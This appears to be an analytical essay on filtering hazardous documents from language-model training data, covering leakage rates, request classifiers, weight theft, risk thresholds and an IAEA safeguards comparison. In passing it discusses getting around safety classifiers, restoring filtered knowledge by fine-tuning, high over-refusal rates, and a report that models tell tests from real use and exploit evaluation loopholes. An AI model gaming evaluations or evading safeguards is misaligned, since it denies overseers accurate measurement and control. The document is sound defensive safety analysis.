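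Suppression added a lot of resistance to fine-tuning. At about 1 billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, and the suppressed model needed 2.09 million. The ratio between the two grew with model size, from 3 at 113 million parameters to 20 at 1 billion. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the number used in pretraining, and a few hundred full-length papers could supply them. It is also far below the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' test, though the two numbers measure different things. A model may learn to predict the wording of medical papers well before it can answer questions about them.

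A document the classifier misses stays in the ordinary training data and never enters the suppression set, so both safeguards fail on it. Suppression can still help if its effect spreads to similar text. There is evidence that it does, because the suppressed models were also worse on medical papers and exam questions from outside the training collection. But the classifier is most likely to miss documents that look unlike the ones it ranked highest, and the effect probably spreads least to those.

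A false positive can also do harm twice, since the model loses a harmless document and may then be trained against it. The threshold for suppression should therefore be higher than the threshold for removal. Suppose R is 100 for removal, so the removal threshold is about 1%. If suppressing a hazardous document prevents another 50 units of harm, and suppressing a harmless one does 5 units of harm, suppression is worthwhile only when the probability of hazard is above 5/55, or about 9%. Glarou and Jaggi also used a higher cutoff for suppression than for removal, but they didn't test other sizes for the suppression set or vary the quality of the classifier.

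The classifier's mistakes can also distort the measurements. Glarou and Jaggi used it to sort some of their test documents into medical and general, so medical text that it failed to recognise could get past the filter and also be left out of the medical test. They added outside tests for this reason. A developer who estimates d from data labelled by the hazard filter risks the same error, and would tend to overestimate d.

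### Hosted, stolen and trusted copies

The developer of a hosted model keeps it on private servers and can check every request and answer. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such checks on Claude Opus 4. Other language models read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information, and slower systems review conversations afterwards. The company also pays outsiders who report ways around the safeguards, and aims to fix these weaknesses within days or weeks. A developer can therefore improve d after release, while the filter's threshold stays fixed until the next training run.

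The report gives no figure that could serve as d, but it says that no classifier is perfect and that testers found a few potentially effective ways around the safeguards, which the company was able to fix. A filter may also need more than one value of d. When the model came out in May 2025, the real-time classifiers covered only biological weapons, so fewer safeguards would have applied to a missed document about chemical weapons. A developer in that position should use a lower threshold for chemistry than for biology if R₀ is the same. The safeguards also focused on long processes that need repeated help. They were not meant to withhold single facts that are easy to find, but missing a document with only such facts does little harm.

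Published test results for later safeguards need the same care as a filter's. Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which supplied a list of warning signs. On a few hundred synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones and had an accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a false positive rate of almost 4% could still get all 80 right by luck.

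In real use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second step reviewed several flagged conversations together and recognised them as discussions of the news. This layering is useful because the second step had context that the first lacked. The government's list also suggests independence, because a hazard filter based on the company's own definitions would be less likely to share the list's omissions.

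All the protection around a hosted model disappears if someone steals the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic describes more than 100 security measures against this, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, since the files are so large that copying them out should be noticeable. Let t be the chance of theft, and assume that a stolen copy would permit as much misuse as an unprotected release. Then

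R = R₀ × [(1 − t)(1 − d) + t].

With R₀ = 3,000 and d = 99%, a 1% chance that the weights are stolen doubles R from 30 to about 60, which moves the best point from A to B. Justifying C would take a chance of about a third. These figures rest on the crude assumption that theft is as harmful as a public release. Thieves are fewer than the users of a public release, but they have already shown skill and bad intent, and may also be able to restore the missing knowledge. Even so, a developer with excellent classifiers should still account for theft when choosing a threshold.

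Some legitimate users need the material that safeguards block. Anthropic can exempt vetted organisations from certain classifier actions while continuing to monitor them. A filter can't make such exceptions, because the model never learned the removed material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users of a hosted model access to a database of dual-use documents, which a filtered model could use when supplied with the text. If vetted scientists could get back most of what they lost this way, losing each document would do less harm and R would rise, much as it would with a removable module. Classifier exemptions therefore favour keeping more data in training, while database access favours removing more.

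### Where should a developer accept false positives?

A developer that will tolerate only so many false positives can choose whether to accept them in training data or in user requests. Suppose a hosted model uses point B and d is 90%, so the remaining harm equals that of 500 unguarded misses. The developer could cut this to 100 either by moving the filter to point C or by raising d to 98% with a stricter request classifier.

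Moving to C loses about four million more harmless documents, or $4 million at the invented price of $1 each. If wrongly blocking a request costs a user 10 cents' worth of time and annoyance, the stricter classifier is cheaper as long as it blocks fewer than 40 million extra harmless requests. That is 0.4% of 10 billion requests but 40% of 100 million, so the developer of a less popular model should almost always choose the classifier. This calculation overstates how much heavy use favours the filter, because the $1 price covers replacement text but not the poorer answers that every later user may get.

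A request classifier's mistakes are also easier to correct than a data filter's. A blocked user notices the problem and can rephrase the question, complain or apply for an exemption, and the developer can adjust the classifier the same week. A researcher who gets a vague answer about immunology can't tell that a filter removed the relevant papers a year earlier. A request classifier can also stop dangerous answers that the model reached by reasoning or found on the web, which even perfect recall on the training data would not prevent.

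The developer of a hosted model should therefore accept most false positives in the request classifier, while filtering the training data enough to limit the damage if the model is stolen. The developer of an open-weight model has to accept them in the data filter, because anyone who runs the model can switch off a classifier placed around it. If a developer plans to host a model first and release it openly later, the filter's threshold should suit the open release, since the developer can't filter the training data again without training a new model.

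Using both safeguards can burden the same people twice. An immunologist may get worse answers because the filter removed harmless papers, then find that the request classifier blocks ordinary questions on the same subject. Testing safeguards separately can underestimate how often they block harmless requests together. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the full set wrongly refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from tests of single safeguards, even though they had set each adjustable detector to block only 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions. A developer should therefore set the limit on false positives for the complete system and check it with the users most likely to be affected, such as biology students, doctors and vaccine researchers.

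## Can an acceptable leakage rate be stated and justified?

Students and doctors can complain when safeguards block too much, but no user can see that a filter has let through too many hazardous documents, so the developer has to set a limit on leakage by reasoning about risk. Someone who says that a filter has an acceptable leakage rate of 1% is claiming that the rate is known, low and acceptable. A developer can have good evidence that the rate is known and low without any evidence that it is acceptable.

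### Measuring what the filter missed

Developers usually measure leakage by running the filter on held-out hazardous documents, and they need at least 299 of them to show a leakage of at most 1%. Those documents may not resemble the hazardous ones in the corpus, so a developer might prefer to search the filtered corpus itself. At point C in the invented corpus, 1,000 hazardous documents remain among 94.9 million, or about one in 95,000. To be 95% confident that no more than 1,000 remain, a reviewer would have to read about 284,000 random documents and find no hazardous ones. If exactly 1,000 remained, the reviewer would expect to find about three in that sample, so a filter would usually pass this check only if it left far fewer than 1,000.

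A language model could do the reading, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, a person would still have to check 284 false alarms. The model would also miss any hazard it didn't recognise.

A second detector, built differently from the filter, offers a cheaper way to estimate leakage. Suppose it finds 50,000 hazardous documents in the unfiltered corpus, and the filter at point B removes 47,500 of them. The estimated recall is then 95%, which is correct. But if the filter and the detector are both best at finding the same obvious documents, this method overestimates recall. The filter might remove 49,000 of the 50,000, and the developer would report a leakage of 2% when the true figure is 5%.

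Even a well-measured leakage rate is low only relative to another rate. A leakage of 1% is low compared with the 20% at point A, but it still lets through 1,000 hazardous documents. If the invented corpus were 43 times as large, roughly the ratio of Beam's corpus to O'Brien and colleagues', the same rate would let through 43,000.

### Working backwards from a tolerated risk

To decide what is acceptable, a developer can start with a tolerable risk and calculate how many leaked documents would produce it. Suppose each leaked document independently has a chance q of supplying a decisive missing piece, meaning information without which some attacker would have failed. With n leaked documents, the chance that at least one does so is

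1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

which is close to nq when nq is small. If the developer tolerates a total chance of 1%, the number of leaked documents can be at most about 0.01 / q.

| Chance per document (q) | Leaked documents allowed | Leakage allowed | Total chance at A | Total chance at B | Total chance at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 18% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
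| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 86% | 39% | 9.5% |

Point B is acceptable if q is one in a million. If q is one in 100,000, only C is acceptable, and barely so. If q is one in 10,000, no point is acceptable, and the developer would need a recall of 99.9%.

The calculation limits the number of leaked documents, so the acceptable rate depends on the size of the corpus. If q is one in 100,000, the developer can leak 1,000 documents whether the corpus contains 100,000 hazardous documents or 4.3 million. Those 1,000 documents are 1% of the hazardous documents in the smaller corpus and about 0.02% in the larger one. A developer who copies an acceptable rate from a small experiment to a much larger training run could therefore allow far too many misses.

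The tolerated 1% also needs a defined scope, because it could cover one model or all of a company's models, over one year or the whole time they are in use. If ten developers each accept an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one of them supplies a decisive piece is almost 10%.

### Why the answer is so uncertain

Leaked documents don't act independently, so the calculation can be wrong in either direction. If the 1,000 documents at point C are ten copies each of 100 papers, they provide about 100 separate chances instead of 1,000, and the total chance at q = 1 in 100,000 falls from 1% to 0.1%. The risk is also lower if an attacker needs several documents together. If an attacker needs three particular documents and the filter misses each independently, the chance that all three remain is one in 8,000 at point B and one in a million at point C, so in this case a small improvement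 in recall greatly reduces the risk.

But misses can cluster around unusual wording, so a filter with 1% leakage overall could still miss every document on one dangerous subject. Documents that describe a technique in unusual terms may also be hard to find with a search engine, which would make a model that has learned them more useful to an attacker and raise q.

The value of q is a much bigger problem. Suppose the developer thinks the three values in the table are equally likely. At point C, the middle value of q gives a chance of 1%, but the average across all three values is 3.5%, and about 90% of that average comes from the highest value. To bring the average down to 1%, the developer would have to limit leaks to about 270 documents. A developer who used the middle value as a best guess would allow almost four times as many.

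Experiments are unlikely to determine q. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was inconclusive about whether access to a whole language model helped or hurt. Detecting a difference of one in 100,000 from a single document would require far more than 100,000 participants. Experts can estimate q, but the developer should present both the estimate and the resulting leakage limit as judgements, not measurements.

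### Borrowing a limit from another industry

The tolerated chance of 1% was invented, but regulators in other industries have set official limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes many of them. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many regulators limit a single person's risk of death to one in a million per year.

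Limits for accidents that kill many people at once vary much more. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly chance ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some regulators are disproportionately strict about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is a yearly chance of 10⁻⁵ / N², so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely.

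These limits, neither of which was designed for epidemics, give very different answers for biological weapons. Righetti estimated that AI could add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Spread over about eight billion people, that is 1.5 in a million per person, only slightly above the common limit for individuals. But Righetti's central estimate for one epidemic is 2.5 million deaths, and the Dutch formula limits the yearly probability of an event that size to about one in six quadrillion. Righetti's estimate of the risk added by AI is tens of trillions of times higher than that. If all the added harm came from leaked documents, in proportion to their number, a leakage rate of about two thirds would meet the individual limit, but even one leaked document would break the Dutch limit.

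Koessler and colleagues still see advantages in stating a limit on risk. A company that sets one in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. The same limit can apply to different threats, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that the company doesn't spend heavily on one while neglecting a greater danger from the other.

Koessler and colleagues object to a firm limit mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about possible attackers. A firm limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. If q is the product of five estimates, a company that lowers each by 37% makes q ten times smaller, and the limit then allows ten times as many leaked documents. Each of the five changes could look like an ordinary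 difference of opinion. One remedy they suggest is to have different assessors estimate different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that nobody can easily adjust the final result.

They recommend that companies use risk limits to inform decisions, mainly by helping to set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. They would use training compute, a poorer indicator of danger, only to identify models that need a closer look. Leakage should probably have a similar role. A developer who finds more leakage than planned should investigate before training, but low leakage isn't enough to show that the finished model is safe.

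A developer who does start from a total risk must also decide how much of it to assign to leakage. The US space industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. Regulators later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A model developer would instead have to divide one total among leaked documents, stolen weights, dangerous reasoning from harmless facts and other causes. If leaked documents were assigned a quarter of the 1%, the limit at q = 1 in 100,000 would fall from 1,000 documents to 250.

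### Reducing leakage as far as is practicable

A principle in British safety law lets organisations act without calculating a precise limit. It says that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means an organisation keeps reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principle comes from a 1974 act on health and safety at work. Regulators usually apply it between two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce, and a risk below the lower limit needs no further reduction.

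For a hazard filter, the result depends on how many times the benefit a cost must be to count as "grossly" disproportionate. At a cost ratio (R) of 100, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning favours point B, because moving to C loses 999 harmless documents for each miss prevented. If the factor is three, the developer should accept up to 300 lost documents per miss prevented, which still favours B. If the factor is ten, the limit is 1,000, which is just enough to justify C. Koessler and colleagues report that critics call the principle vague and blame it for excessive caution and for holding back innovation.

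The advantage of the ALARP test over a fixed leakage rate is that the developer has to consider every practicable improvement, not only a different threshold. Suppose a developer at point B could halve the number of misses by labelling a few thousand more documents. Leaving the filter as it is would fail the test, even if a leakage of 5% met a published limit. The acceptable rate should also fall as classifiers improve, so a developer might be able to defend 5% one year and not the next.

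A very leaky filter can be acceptable under ALARP alone. If the only available classifier is poor and improving it is very expensive, a leakage of 20% might be as low as is practicable and still be too dangerous. The upper limit is supposed to prevent this, but to set it the developer has to work out what level of leakage is unacceptable, with the same uncertainty about q.

### Adding little to the existing danger

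Another approach is to accept any leakage that adds little to the risk people already face. For dangers that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the added risk, and stress that it should be an absolute amount rather than a percentage. Their example is that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Existing danger is hard to define because the baseline could be a world without AI, the models people can use today, or only competitors' models. If a competitor has already released a similar open-weight model without filtering its data, almost any leakage adds little danger, because an attacker can download that model instead. Every developer could then point to another as a reason not to filter. Koessler and colleagues warn of a worse version, in which companies also count the models they expect competitors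 to release, so each behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Small additions can also accumulate. If each new model may increase the existing risk by a tenth, the risk can more than double after eight releases, even if every release passes the test. Measuring each release against a fixed baseline, such as the risk in a particular year, would avoid this. Developers would then have to share the allowed increase, which one company can't arrange alone.

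A single developer can reasonably compare its model with competitors to judge how much harm its filter prevents. That comparison is a poor basis for a rule that applies to all developers, because the rule affects which competing models will exist.

### Judging the trained model instead

Some developers may prefer to test the finished model instead of setting a leakage rate. They could make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the simplest kind, an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the model can't provide dangerous help even without safeguards. If the argument succeeds, it doesn't matter how many hazardous documents the filter missed.

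This approach has considerable merit because the danger comes from what the model can do. Testing the model can reveal dangerous reasoning that draws on harmless documents, which even a perfect filter wouldn't prevent. It also doesn't require anyone to label every document as hazardous or harmless.

But it is hard to prove that a capable model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, and said that such judgements take longer as models approach a dangerous level of ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. For an open-weight model, the developer must also show that the ability would still be absent after an attacker trained the model further on hazardous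 text. Most filtered models would probably fail that test at a modest cost to the attacker.

Tests of the model can also miss the knowledge that a leak adds. Suppose an attacker could need any of 1,000 details, and leaked documents taught the model five of them. A test of 100 random details would include none of the five about 59% of the time. Even if it included one, the score would rise by only one point, which is easy to mistake for chance. A low score on a broad test is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know a particular fact, even when it is good evidence that the model doesn't know the subject.

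A developer can also measure leakage before training and fix the filter cheaply, whereas a failed test of the finished model may mean an expensive training run was wasted. It therefore makes sense to set a leakage target as an engineering requirement and base the release decision mainly on tests of the model.

### How nuclear inspectors state their error rates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked with stated error rates for decades. Its inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group identified four quantities the agency needed: how much material matters, how quickly inspectors must detect its loss, how likely they must be to detect it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. The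 group submitted numerical estimates in 1977.

The first of these is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets it at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The time limits depend on how fast someone could turn the material into weapon parts, which the agency estimates at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel. The glossary gives 1% as an example false alarm probability. The agency sets the required detection probability for each country in an internal document.

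From these figures, the inspectors can calculate how much to check. If a store contains N containers and a thief would have to empty D of them to collect a significant quantity, the number to check is

N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where β is the accepted chance of missing the theft. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 1 kg of plutonium each, so that D is eight. The inspectors need to check 83 containers for a 50% chance of finding an empty one, and 313 for a 95% chance. They don't need to check them all, because a thief who wants a bomb can't empty just one.

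Critics dispute the significant quantity itself. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often mistake it for the minimum needed for a weapon, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium instead of 8. At 4 kg, inspectors would have to check 160 containers instead of 83 for a 50% chance of detection. Moore says that halving the official figure would require inspections about twice as often, which would be politically difficult because the agency is chronically short of money. The figure appears to be purely physical, but it therefore also depends on what member states will pay for. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, the agency kept its detection goals for many years despite criticism but no longer applied them everywhere.

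In large plants, inspectors may also be unable to meet the goals by measurement alone. The glossary gives an expected measurement uncertainty of 1% for plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. In a plant that handles 800 kg between two stocktakes, that is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. If inspectors raise an alarm only when the apparent loss exceeds three times the uncertainty, they will detect a real loss of 8 kg about 2% of the time. Partly for this reason, they also use cameras and seals.

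A hazard filter has the same problem with scale. A bomb takes the same amount of plutonium however large the plant is, but the measurement error grows with the plant. Similarly, the number of documents it takes to help an attacker stays the same as the corpus grows, while the number of missed documents increases.

### What a hazard filter lacks

The biggest difference from nuclear safeguards is that hazard can't be measured by counting documents the way it can by weighing plutonium. Any 8 kg of plutonium metal is roughly as useful as any other 8 kg, but one leaked protocol may matter more than 10,000 news reports. Nobody can therefore define a significant number of documents the way the IAEA defines a significant quantity of plutonium. Inspectors also know what total to expect because plant operators declare how much material they have, whereas the developer of a filter doesn't know how many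 hazardous documents the corpus contained before filtering.

An alarm also serves a different purpose in nuclear inspection, where inspectors investigate before accusing anyone, so a false alarm mainly creates extra work. A filter usually deletes the document without investigation. Inspectors can also sometimes detect a theft before anyone builds a weapon, whereas a developer who discovers a leak after publishing an open-weight model can't recall the copies.

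Developers could still borrow some of the method. Biosecurity experts could identify the steps where attackers most often fail, then define a "significant set" of documents for each, meaning any collection that would let a novice complete that step. The developer would report the chance that at least one complete set remained after filtering. This would be more informative than the share of hazardous documents that leaked, because removing thousands of copies of a well-known fact would not improve the result. The measure would also require the most effort for steps that a novice could complete with a single document, since the filter would have to catch every such document.

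An outside inspector could test the filter by secretly adding known hazardous documents to the corpus and counting how many came through. The developer would then delete all the added documents before training. If the inspector wrote them in many styles and kept them secret beforehand, the developer couldn't tune the filter to the test. The test would still rely on a guess about what real hazards look like, but at least the inspector would make that guess instead of the developer.

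The nuclear example also shows that an imperfect number can be useful. Inspectors have planned their work around 8 kg even though critics think it is too high, and the critics can say exactly what they would change and what it would cost. A stated leakage limit could be useful in the same way if the people who set it admitted that it was partly a convention.

### What companies and governments require

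Companies have promised to limit risk but have mostly not stated those limits as numbers. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimated risk or in other ways. That year, Koessler and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all defined thresholds by ability, and that companies didn't appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most such efforts remained voluntary.

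Anthropic's policy, as it stood in May 2025, has such a threshold. It requires stronger protections when a model can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic promises to keep risks "below acceptable levels" but doesn't state an acceptable probability of catastrophe. It lists seven criteria for protecting a released model, including threat modelling, several layers of defence, adversarial testing and rapid repair of weaknesses. None of them concerns filtering training data, so the policy gives a developer no leakage rate to meet. This isn't necessarily a flaw for a hosted model, but the criteria would be a poor guide for an open release, where most of the listed protections wouldn't work.

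European law also requires a judgement instead of a number. According to Koessler and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires safety measures for the most powerful general-purpose models to be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. For a separate category of systems that the Act calls high-risk, the risk remaining after safety measures must be "judged to be acceptable". An unexplained leakage rate of 1% could fail requirements worded like this even though a well-argued 5% could meet them.

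### Who should choose the limit?

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set limits on risk, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. A company keeps most of the profit from a more capable model, while other people bear most of the harm from an attack. Regulators can also hold public consultations, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for its safety goals in 1983.

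A regulator would be unwise to write a leakage rate into law. The right rate depends on the size of the corpus, the quality of the classifier and whether the developer will publish the weights, and all of these can change faster than a law can. It seems better for a government to set the tolerable risk and estimate the number of likely attackers, since it has intelligence that companies lack. The developer could then calculate a leakage limit from these figures, and an independent body could check the calculation and the filter. If no regulator sets a tolerable risk, the developer should still state the one it is using, because choosing any threshold means accepting some risk.

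Vaccine researchers and others who use dual-use knowledge should also have a say in setting the rate. A regulator whom the public will blame for an attack but not for a delayed treatment has a reason to set the acceptable leakage rate too low. Requiring the developer to report lost documents alongside missed ones would make the loss harder to ignore.

### What would publishing the figure give away?

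An attacker learns very little from an overall leakage rate. Someone who knows that a model was trained on 1% of the hazardous documents in its corpus still doesn't know which ones. A detailed breakdown is more dangerous. If a developer reported a leakage of 1% for most pathogens and 40% for one family of toxins, attackers would know which toxins to ask the model about. Anthropic withholds details of the threats it considers most serious for a similar reason, to avoid encouraging people to attempt them.

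Publishing the filtered corpus could reveal more than publishing any error rate. If the unfiltered corpus is already public, anyone can compare the two and recover the list of removed documents. At point B, about 9% of the documents on that list would be hazardous, compared with 0.1% of the original corpus, so hazardous documents would be about 87 times easier to find. At point C, they would be only about 19 times easier to find, because the list would contain many more harmless documents. A developer should therefore consider this comparison before publishing either version.

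Publishing error rates at several thresholds would also show how much weight the company's chosen threshold gives to missed documents relative to lost data, and outsiders might think that weight too low. That scrutiny is a good reason to publish, though companies may dislike it. The IAEA publishes its significant quantities and keeps its plans for each country internal. A developer could similarly publish the overall leakage, its uncertainty, the tolerated risk and the method of calculation, while giving the breakdown by subject only to a regulator or an independent inspector.
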